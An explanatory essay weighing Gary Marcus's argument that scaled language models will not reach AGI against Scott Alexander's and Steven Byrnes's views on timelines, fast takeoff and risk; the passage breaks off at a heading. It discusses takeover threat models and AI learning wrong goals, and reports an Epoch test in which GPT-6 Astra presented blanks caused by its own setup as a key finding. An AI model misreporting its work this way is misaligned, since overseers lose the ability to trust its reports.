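# Gary Marcus's scaling skepticism and the risk from advanced AI

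## What Marcus claims, and what would have to be added to conclude that AI is safe

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and one of the best-known critics of how the AI industry builds its products. He was also founder and chief executive of Geometric.AI, a machine learning company that Uber bought. His central claim is that making today's language models bigger will not produce a machine with the general intelligence of a person. Marcus doesn't conclude from this that talk of an AI catastrophe is overblown, though some people do. That conclusion requires two further premises, which he doesn't defend in his technical work.

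A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a system that computes its output using a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving a model with more parameters, data and computing power while keeping its basic design. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can, though writers differ on the exact threshold.

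### The case against scaling

In 2020 OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which reported that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power law in its size. The error L is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is a positive constant, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−α). The paper found similar curves for data and computing power, some of them across more than seven orders of magnitude. Many people in the field concluded that size was the only thing left to work on. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, announced that the game was over.

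Marcus had objected two months earlier, in an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He develops the objection in a Fortune essay, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025). The curves measure how well a model predicts words, and he doubts that this amounts to comprehension. They are also only observed trends, like Moore's Law in chip production, and such trends can stop. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked him for saying so in 2022. By late 2024, Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, was making the same comparison with Moore's Law.

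In the Fortune essay, Marcus uses Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as evidence. Musk had promised the smartest AI on earth, built with 15 times the computing power of Grok 2. Marcus has three complaints about such models, and he found an example of each in Grok 3.

- **Unreliable reasoning.** The machine learning researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that Grok 3 sometimes stumbled on basic math and spelling.
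- **Errors that come back in new forms.** Language models have always made things up, and each new one makes up something different. Grok 3 told Marcus with certainty that a 5.6-magnitude earthquake had struck Billings, Montana, on February 10. There was no such earthquake.
- **No dependable world model**, meaning an internal representation of things, their properties and their causes that a system can consult and update. Grok 3 could not label the basic parts of a bicycle. Marcus files this under visual comprehension, but it fits here too: a system that knew how a bicycle works would know which part drives which.

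Marcus thinks more data wouldn't fix this, because an LLM produces a likely continuation and has no separate record of the world to check it against. More text makes the likely continuation right more often, but still gives the model no way to check it. He gave a second example in *How to Rethink A.I.* (The New York Times, 2025), where he wrote that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and judged it only moderately better.

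In early 2025, the industry was already responding by giving models extra computing time to reason before they reply. Marcus granted that this would help for a while on some problems. But he noticed that the demonstrations were all in math and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of training data and check it automatically. He expected the method to do much worse in the open-ended world, where nobody can check answers that way. This is the prediction in the essay most worth checking against later events.

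Marcus's own remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which Belle and Marcus define in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* as joining neural networks with symbolic reasoning (explicit rules, stored facts or logical procedures). For example, when asked to multiply two long numbers, a pure LLM predicts the digits of the answer, while a neurosymbolic system can write a line of code, run it and report the result. Marcus regards this pairing as only a first step, to be followed by stored knowledge, better reasoning and world models.

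Some AI researchers doubt that symbols are the right thing to add. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, is known for the "bitter lesson" that general methods that draw on computing power eventually beat hand-built knowledge. In Scientific American, he says a hand-crafted symbolic element is probably a mistake. LeCun says in the same article that neurosymbolic approaches are incompatible with the way neural networks learn.

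### Where the claim stands in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Mathlib Initiative and the organization behind Lean both confirmed the proof.

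Two days later, Marcus (2026) published *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*. He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it did not show AGI, because Alpöge had steered the work for months and a general intelligence would not have needed him. Alpöge and Claude had also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formalized mathematics that has no equivalent in fields like medicine or business. Marcus compared the event to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and led to little else. He also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long, which was Alpöge's own figure. A day later, Alpöge admitted that the number was a joke. Landymore puts the true length at about 60,000 pages, which is still far too long for anyone to read.

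The Deep Blue comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes software and drafts reports. The point about human guidance is better, but it describes one proof, and another from the same month needed much less guidance.

This was the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about quantum computers. The conjecture is that if a polynomial of degree d in any number of yes-or-no variables stays between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, then at least one variable is influential, meaning that flipping it changes the polynomial's value, on average, by at least one over some fixed power of d. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why he and Andris Ambainis cared about it. When a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of outputting yes is a polynomial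 of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, then the next, and stop when no remaining variable has much influence. So for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, the ordinary computer never needs exponentially more reads than the quantum algorithm.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) set its research system to work on the problem, running a non-public Anthropic model. Swayne's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day, and that Lean accepted it. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) adds that the system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. People chose the problem and built the system, and the proof draws on earlier human ideas, but the system reached it in three days, without months of steering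 by an exceptional mathematician. The proof is also readable. Aaronson notes that experts have understood it and that four of them have already written an exposition.

Marcus's point about checking still stands after both proofs, because the proof checker Lean verified them. Ordinary office work shows how models do without such a checker.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been trying to automate its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's daily work in November 2026, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. In hand grading, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an October round, defines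 the score as the share of a human employee's grading criteria that the work meets. Epoch would hand over a task only at 100%.

In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models under test so little room to write that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about the models. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to use, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment, which is roughly the pattern Marcus predicted in Fortune.

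### Unreliable now, or incapable forever?

The claim that LLMs are still unreliable at some work holds up well. "LLMs cannot reach AGI" is a much broader claim, because it covers every model anyone will ever build by scaling. A failed task in November 2026 supports this broader claim only if there is reason to think such failures will persist.

So far, the trend points the other way. In Epoch's October round, the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's next release gained 17 points within a month, while OpenAI's gained nothing. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and the staff had begun to use it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects such as architecture, animation and graphic design,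 where human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. It still failed on about five projects in six, but the success rate had risen about sixfold, even in work such as architectural drawing where no proof checker can help.

Much also depends on how AGI is defined. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. By that definition, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He finds large gaps in what it can do, but says they no longer consist of simple errors or hallucinations. If he is right, the bicycle and the earthquake are poor examples of what is wrong with the models of late 2026. Marcus (2026) disagrees. In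 *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he still describes the systems as unreliable and poor at following instructions.

### Does Claude with tools count as an LLM?

Marcus himself raised another difficulty for the prediction. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that lets the model read files, write and run code, and react to the results. After its source code leaked, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line file at its center, with 486 branch points written as ordinary IF-THEN logic. He called the product neurosymbolic, said that this, not scaling, had made it better, and claimed vindication. He also counts Code Interpreter, the feature that lets a chatbot run programs, as neurosymbolic, because he holds that any model that calls code is relying partly on symbolic AI.

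Almost any program contains IF-THEN branches, so finding some in the wrapper doesn't show that the wrapper is responsible for the results. One would want to compare an old and a new model in the same wrapper, and then one model with and without the wrapper. The results above don't separate the model's contribution from the wrapper's. The Center for AI Safety tested newer models and stronger supporting software together, and Aaronson writes that he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed compared with the model inside it.

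Even if Marcus is right about the classification, his prediction is only about pure LLMs, and the leading companies increasingly sell something else. In a post on X, Marcus has insisted that he meant this all along, and that he argued in the 2022 article that pure scaling of LLMs would not reach AGI. That is fair, but his prediction would still be true if a future Claude with code, search and a proof checker did everything a person can do. It would then be no comfort to anyone who had taken it to mean that AGI was far away.

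### From the claim to the comfort

Written out, the reassuring argument goes like this:

1. Scaled LLMs will not become AGI.
2. No other route to AGI will arrive soon.
3. Only AGI could do catastrophic harm.
4. So there is no serious danger from AI.

Even if all three premises are true, they show at most that there is no serious danger soon, because the second premise is limited to "soon". The argument also needs all three to be true. Someone who gave the first premise a 90% chance, and each of the other two a 70% chance given the ones before it, would give all three together only a 44% chance.

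Marcus's technical work supports premise 1. His examples, his doubts about what the scaling curves measure and his point about checkable domains are reasons to think that size alone won't produce advanced AI, though how strong those reasons still are is debatable.

These claims do not support premise 2, and much of what Marcus writes counts against it. He has argued for 25 years that a better design exists, so he is not saying that AGI is impossible. In Fortune, he urged investors to put money into new ideas, and by 2026 he held that the first of the four steps he laid out in 2020 had happened and that the other three would follow in time. He has also put probabilities on a paradigm shift, a change in how AI is built that goes beyond enlarging the current design. Premise 2 is about timing, where his record is weakest. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*,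 Marcus (2024) wrote that generative AI would soon flame out, and in November 2026 he conceded that its inflated valuations had lasted a lot longer than he expected.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Showing that a system reasons badly doesn't show that it can't do damage, and if people connect that system to email, bank accounts and other companies' servers, its bad reasoning becomes part of the danger. Marcus recognizes this. After a run of incidents with AI agents, programs that act on their own over the internet, he demanded that they be withdrawn until someone can fix them, like a car with defective brakes (*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus, 2026).

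## Marcus and Scott Alexander: does AI need a new paradigm, and how long would one take?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. He has disputed Marcus's view twice. In June 2022 the two men argued about whether bigger models would be enough to reach AGI. In May 2026 Alexander argued that AGI could come soon even if bigger models aren't enough.

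### The 2022 exchange

Marcus often gave OpenAI's language models short stories to complete and published the silly endings. When a story had someone put one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 gave the total as 24. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3, which correctly gave four. The newer model passed five to seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks. Alexander scored it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He allowed that GPTs might still lack some human kind of intelligence, but he thought Marcus's examples couldn't show this if the next model kept getting them right.

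In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the answers had improved but the understanding behind them hadn't. His collaborator Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the new one had got worse at anything. When Davis went through the full set of prompts from one of his and Marcus's articles, he found a much smaller improvement, and the new model did worse on some prompts. Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find lots of failures.

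Alexander's second essay, "Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling", appeared on Astral Codex Ten a few days later. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. Alexander used 100 trillion for the human brain, a figure he called irresponsible. On those numbers, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and could reason a little, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and could reason noticeably better. He didn't see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized system would fall short. He asked why, if GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, some later GPT shouldn't reach 100%.

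Marcus argued that the models lack a world model. Alexander doubted that people have one in any strict sense, and put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. She scored 73% and GPT-3 scored 63%. A five-year-old has all the parts of the brain that adults have, so her bad answers come from doing the same thing less well. The scores match 11 and 9.5 out of 15, and Alexander's first essay had 15 prompts, so the gap was probably a question and a half. One child's answers to 15 questions are very weak evidence about scaling, but they cast doubt on inferring a missing component from silly mistakes.

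Alexander then suggested that world-modeling might emerge by itself once a network is large enough, much as human abilities appeared after evolution scaled up an ape's brain. He put the odds of this at close to 50-50.

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had described him as claiming the failures were proof, when he had said only that they were evidence and a reason to invest in other approaches. (Alexander's essay now reads "provide evidence" where Marcus quotes "prove".) Alexander had also described how Uzbek peasants struggled with simple logic puzzles given to them by the Soviet psychologist Luria. Marcus thought such human failings were irrelevant. People are bad at arithmetic, he argued, but nobody could claim AGI by building a machine that makes arithmetic errors.

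Marcus is right that evidence needn't be proof, but GPT-3's failures were weak evidence against scaling. Someone who believed in scaling would also have expected a model that small to fail. To tell the two views apart, one would need a kind of problem on which bigger models do no better. Marcus had something closer to this in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models that had just come out. Performance improved steadily with model size on many tasks but improved little or not at all on others, and the BIG-bench paper said that some of the gaps would need new approaches.

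Scott Aaronson asked Marcus to name a task that even GPT-10 would fail without new ideas. Marcus chose answering subtle questions about the characters in whole novels and films. He promised to post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could do that. Nobody can hold him to that promise now, because developers no longer just make GPT-3 bigger. They have also added training on human feedback and step-by-step reasoning.

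### What the odds mean

Alexander had ended his essay with five predictions. Two were about language models before 2030. He gave a 97% chance that one would be significantly better by Marcus's own admission, and a 66% chance that one would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. The other three were about whatever system most people eventually agree to call AGI. He gave a 90% chance that it would descend from the kind of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) behind GPT-3, a 66% chance that it would do so without a turn to the kind of neurosymbolic systems Marcus favors, and a 40% chance that it would do so without any further paradigm shift.

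Marcus took up the last two as bets and gave his own numbers. He calculated Alexander's odds for the first two rows below by subtracting from 100%.

| Claim | Marcus | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a paradigm shift | 90% | 60% |
| AGI needs symbol manipulation | 80% | 34% |
| Scaling current kinds of network is enough | under 20% | 40% |

The 34% is probably a little high, because it includes the 10% of cases in which AGI doesn't descend from deep learning, and some of those might not use symbols either. Alexander's real figure is between 24% and 34%.

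A bigger problem is that the two men meant different things by a paradigm shift. Alexander's "no paradigm shift" allowed for as much change as AI had gone through between 2015 and 2022, which included the invention in 2017 of the transformer, the network design that LLMs use. Marcus would count it as a shift if developers made an LLM one component of a larger system that had a memory for storing and retrieving symbolic statements. The same system could therefore be a paradigm shift for Marcus but not for Alexander.

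OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an example. The organization behind the ARC-AGI tests, which place a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, reported that Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each environment, recording where things were and what the controls did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily" vindicating after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. He added that he didn't know how robust the ability was and that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the system works. The result favors Marcus if OpenAI's engineers designed the ability in, but looks more like what Alexander had guessed in 2022 if it emerged from training. In both cases, part of the shift that Marcus thought necessary has already arrived, so the difference hardly matters to anyone hoping for a long delay.

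### A mind unlike ours

Alexander also made an argument that doesn't depend on scaling, which is that a language model could be deadly even if it works quite differently from human thought. He imagined alien archaeologists who visit Earth long after some future GPT has killed everyone. They find that it was only matching patterns from the careers of Caesar and Alexander the Great, and conclude that it never showed any true intelligence.

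People have repeatedly been wrong about which feats require general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred poetry. Deep Blue could beat grandmasters but couldn't even play checkers. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Marcus's doctoral collaborator, makes a related distinction between whether GPT-3 works like the human mind and whether a machine can match human abilities, since airplanes fly without working like birds.

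This is another reason to doubt the premise that only AGI could do catastrophic harm. But it doesn't show that GPT-like systems will become that powerful, and Alexander said he had no idea where they would end up.

### A bet with a date on it

The two AGI bets that Marcus accepted from Alexander have no deadline, so someone could agree with him on both and still expect AGI next year. But about a week earlier, he had offered a bet with a deadline.

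At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's, and turned this into five tests:

- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives;
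- do the same for a novel;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could pass three of them in 2029. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to pass all three.

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that others had joined in and the pot had grown to $500,000 within days. Musk didn't answer. Marcus (2026) writes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that he has since offered a million dollars against each of two later Musk predictions, and that Musk didn't reply to those offers either.

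Unlike most of Marcus's technical criticism, his letter to Musk includes an argument about timing. He wrote that current methods struggle with rare situations, that intelligence has many parts that work in different ways, and that engineers have no good method for building and debugging anything so complicated. Seven years, he argued, might not be enough to invent the missing tools and put them into production. These are reasonable grounds for expecting delay, and they apply to any design. But Marcus was arguing only about 2029, so he could win the bet even if AGI arrived in 2030.

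Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a different bet from Marcus. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks, some of which most people couldn't do. Brundage would win if AI could do eight of them by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needed to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. In September 2026 Marcus said AI had done approximately zero of the tasks so far.

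### "New Paradigms Won't Save You"

By 2026 Alexander often heard the argument that LLMs can't become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far off to worry about. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he grants the first two claims for the sake of argument but disputes that the conclusion follows from them.

To judge how new the paradigm would have to be, Alexander treats AI designs as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off if it doesn't descend from LLMs. Neural networks date from the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron (an early network with several layers) from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010 and the transformer from 2017. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. He notes that even the skeptics tend to see the transformer as the wrong turn. Yann LeCun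 thinks AGI may come from deep learning without LLMs, and Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander therefore expects the missing advance to be about as big as the transformer, or at worst about as big as deep learning.

Alexander uses Lindy's Law to estimate how long such an advance would take. This rule of thumb applies when one knows only how long a process has been running. He illustrates it with a geyser in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. If a visitor knows only that the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, arriving in the final hour before the next eruption would be a remarkable coincidence.

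The formula follows from one assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. Let the last advance be s years old. The next one comes within t years only if the whole gap is no longer than s + t years, which means that at least a fraction s/(s + t) of it has already passed. The chance of that is

1 − s/(s + t) = t/(s + t).

The chance is 25% when t is s/3 and 50% when t equals s. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning was 16 years old, so the chance of an advance as large as that is 25% within a little over five years and 50% within 16. Alexander remarks that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will take about the same time, three to five years.

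### How far to trust the rule

The answer depends heavily on s. Alexander's choice of 9 or 16 years is fair to Marcus, because Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning should stay, as one tool among many. Someone who instead thought that AGI required an advance as basic as neural networks themselves would put s at about 70 years, which would move the 25% point out to about 23 years.

The rule can also be badly wrong in a single case. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given even odds of another landmark by 1985. The next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. The rule implied about a one-in-five chance of a wait at least that long, so this case doesn't refute it, but it does show how imprecise its predictions are.

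A more serious difficulty is that AGI might need several advances. Marcus pointed to a list of open challenges from LeCun and said that any one of them might require a paradigm shift. Suppose AGI needs two advances the size of the transformer, and the wait for each follows the nine-year rule independently. If researchers can pursue both at once, the 25% point moves from three years to nine. If they can't start on the second until they have the first, it moves to about 12. That is still well within most people's lifetimes, but no longer close to the forecasts of those who expect LLMs to be enough.

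Alexander answers two objections himself. One is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, so the next paradigm will be harder to find. He replies that fields also gain researchers as they age, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems will increasingly help. He expects progress to be faster than Lindy's Law implies.

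The other objection is that a new idea takes years to become a working product. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander says that developers spent most of that time scaling up and that the computing power now exists, so a company that found a new design in 2030 could quickly train a model on the scale of the human brain. This is plausible if the new design runs well on the same chips and improves with more computing power. A design that needed different hardware, or years of the painstaking engineering Marcus described to Musk, would take longer.

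He also thinks that AI companies won't pursue new paradigms seriously while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume. This is in tension with his use of Lindy's Law, because if the companies aren't looking very hard now, the next paradigm could take longer to arrive than the history suggests. A few months would also be enough only if one of those proposals works, and he gives no evidence that one would.

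### Which disagreement matters more

A made-up example shows how much turns on the delay. Assume that if LLMs are enough, there is an 80% chance of AGI within ten years. Assume that otherwise AGI needs one more advance as big as deep learning and arrives along with it, which by Alexander's rule has a chance of 10/26, or about 38%. Someone who gives LLMs a 40% chance of being enough, as Alexander in effect did in 2022, then gets

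0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 10/26 ≈ 55%.

With a 20% chance, the top of Marcus's range, the total is 47%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation assuming only a 10% chance that the new advance arrives within the ten years.

| Chance that LLMs are enough | AGI within ten years, if the advance has a 38% chance | AGI within ten years, if the advance has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 38% |
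| 20% | 47% | 24% |

Switching from Alexander's view of LLMs to Marcus's lowers the total by 8 points in one column and 14 in the other. Switching from the shorter delay to the longer one lowers it by 17 points in the top row and 23 in the bottom row. The total therefore depends less on the question Marcus and Alexander debated in June 2022 than on how long the alternative would take.

The 10% figure isn't absurd, because Alexander's own rule gives almost exactly that if AGI needs two advances as big as deep learning, one after the other. So a skeptic who wants to reassure people would do better to argue that several large discoveries are missing than to collect more chatbot mistakes. Even then, the example leaves nearly a one-in-four chance of AGI within ten years.

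## Steven Byrnes: expecting language models to stall and fearing what comes next

Steven Byrnes holds a view of LLMs close to Marcus's, which Scott Alexander granted only for the sake of argument. Byrnes is a full-time AI safety researcher who studies how a machine could learn the way a human brain does, and how to make such a machine safe. He expects LLMs to fall short of transformative AI (AI that would radically change the world), and this makes him slightly more worried.

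Byrnes usually sounds less confident than Marcus that language models will stall, and he ended one such forecast with "Shrug." In 2025 he wrote more bluntly that LLMs would never reach superintelligence, no matter what was added to them, though he added that he could be wrong. He keeps most of his reasons to himself because, if they are correct, they might help someone build something more dangerous. His agreement is therefore weak evidence for Marcus's view. His work is more useful for its account of what would follow if Marcus were right.

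### What a plateau would show

In 2023 Byrnes wrote a Q&A for people who, like him, expected LLMs to plateau. One question was whether a plateau would prove that worries about existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) were wrong. He answered "a million times no". A plateau is relevant to when transformative AI arrives and what kind of algorithm it uses, but not to whether it will go well for people once somebody has built it.

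The case for existential risk is also older than LLMs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists warnings from Norbert Wiener in 1950 and Alan Turing in 1951, and summarizes the case in a few arguments. It is hard to write down a goal that fully captures what one means. A system may learn a different goal from the one its trainers specified. In a conflict of interests, the more intelligent side has a large advantage. These arguments could be wrong, but they don't depend on AI working by next-word prediction, so a chatbot's failure to label a bicycle doesn't refute them.

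Byrnes added that he would be slightly less concerned if he thought scaling LLMs would be enough. He expects their successor to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, and he thinks this generally makes a system harder to keep safe. He argued that reinforcement learning is central in the brain, whereas in LLMs it was a finishing step after the model had learned from human text.

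In June 2026 Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau" from the post. He pointed out that chess programs show no sign of a plateau, since each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet they won't take over the world. He now says that LLMs may keep getting better at some things while staying bad at others that matter. This claim fits the mathematical proofs of November 2026 better than the original wording did, but it's also harder to test. His usual example of something LLMs can't do is start a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Hardly any person can do that either, so an AI could become very dangerous long before it could.

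His view also changes which policies make sense. He thought a pause on training giant models would probably help if LLMs were the route to transformative AI. If they weren't, he thought a pause would probably backfire, because researchers who couldn't scale up would spend more time looking for new algorithms. One reader objected that LLMs speed up all kinds of research, so holding them back would slow that search too. Byrnes agreed that there were considerations on both sides.

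### How an obscure algorithm could take over

In 2025 Byrnes described what he expects to come after LLMs. His argument is about takeoff, the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it.

Byrnes thinks the human cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, and that the algorithm must be fairly simple because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, along with those for the rest of the body. People invented farming, computers and rockets with that same algorithm, unmodified. Nobody knows how it works, but the brain shows that such an algorithm exists, and researchers are looking for it.

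Byrnes explained why no one has found it by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved despite a million-dollar prize and, for all anyone knew, had a short, elegant proof. The comparison is weaker now because the proof that Alpöge and Claude produced is enormously long. A shorter one may exist, but Byrnes's point about the cortex is stronger.

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to run a human-level system at human speed, and even to train it. Training would take about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, or 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations instead of 2 × 10²⁵. He bases this guess on estimates of what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay, although much of the rest of the essay depends on it.

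The third step explains why there would be little warning. LLMs became useful quickly because they imitate what people have written. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. For most of that time, LLMs would do better at everything it could do, so few people would pay attention. By the time it did something impressive, most of the work would be over. Byrnes puts the remaining research at 0 to 30 person-years. AI 2027, a scenario that predicts LLMs will get there, puts it at millions.

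So the takeoff would be fast. Byrnes allows zero to two years between a system that looks irrelevant and superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He borrows a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI systems doing AI research will make the effort rise even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right algorithm, so a small group could reach superintelligence without AI systems helping with the research. He expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, probably before anyone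 has released the new kind of AI as a product.

### Wouldn't weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, made the main objection in the comments. He argued that somebody will have a worse version of the new algorithm before anyone has a complete one. Developers could combine that version with LLMs, or train it on human text as well, and get something useful early. The algorithm would also be inefficient at first. He expects that, more than a year before superintelligence fits on a gaming chip, someone with a huge cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. That would speed up progress, but people would see superintelligence coming.

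He also argued that the AlphaZero comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill, and they got quite far with help from human knowledge. He estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more computation, which is a lot if the first version already fills a data center.

Byrnes replied that the useful parts of the brain's design are mostly things LLM developers already know about, and that the cortex, which he considers the crucial part, can't be added to an LLM. Mixing in imitation might even do harm, he said, because an LLM learns to say what it sees people say in a given context. A smart person who hears something she doesn't understand says "huh?" and tries to work it out. She would probably learn less if a module made her repeat it instead.

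Greenblatt answered that people do learn from one another, and that training on human work gives LLMs skills that carry over to new settings. He argued that it doesn't matter whether the brain's algorithm imitates, as long as developers can find some way to use the large store of human text. In his view, they will try because the text is so valuable.

Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 top-end AI chips goes from something unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. But his forecast for takeoff was roughly six months to a few years, which overlaps with Byrnes's. They disagree more about how much computing power the first systems will need, and how much the world will have changed by the time those systems arrive.

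A gradual takeoff looks more likely for the kind of AI that Marcus wants. In Antithesis' 2026 interview *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he extends his claim about the symbolic code in Claude Code to the big AI companies. If he's right, his paradigm is already arriving a piece at a time, inside systems that millions of people use. Byrnes's sudden takeoff instead requires a successor that gives almost no benefit until it is nearly finished. Byrnes's point about plateaus does not depend on a sudden takeoff, since a system that took ten years to arrive could still have the wrong goals.

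### Would Marcus's kind of AI be easier to align?

Marcus sees the problem of goals as another reason to move on from LLMs. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports that he told a conference audience in December 2025, "You can't really align them." Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. He said an LLM still hallucinates when told not to, and may still harm people when told not to. He linked this to the lack of a world model. He also said that LLMs at least give people a chance to think about what life with real AGI would be like.

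He expanded on this in an interview with Communications of the ACM, arguing that a model can't obey an instruction to avoid copyrighted material if it can't judge what is copyrighted. He also argued that it won't reliably follow a principle such as not discriminating by race or sex, because it has learned from data full of old stereotypes and tends to reproduce them.

This is a good argument that a prompt is a poor safety mechanism, but it doesn't show that a system with a world model would be a good one. Marcus himself once treated values and understanding as separate problems. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he complained that systems that learn everything from raw data have no built-in values and no innate understanding of the world. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the other.

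Practice on LLMs, the "dress rehearsal," will be useful if the successor works like an LLM with better parts. But if Byrnes is right about the successor, developers will get very little chance to test anything like it before it becomes dangerous.

### What a readable world model could buy

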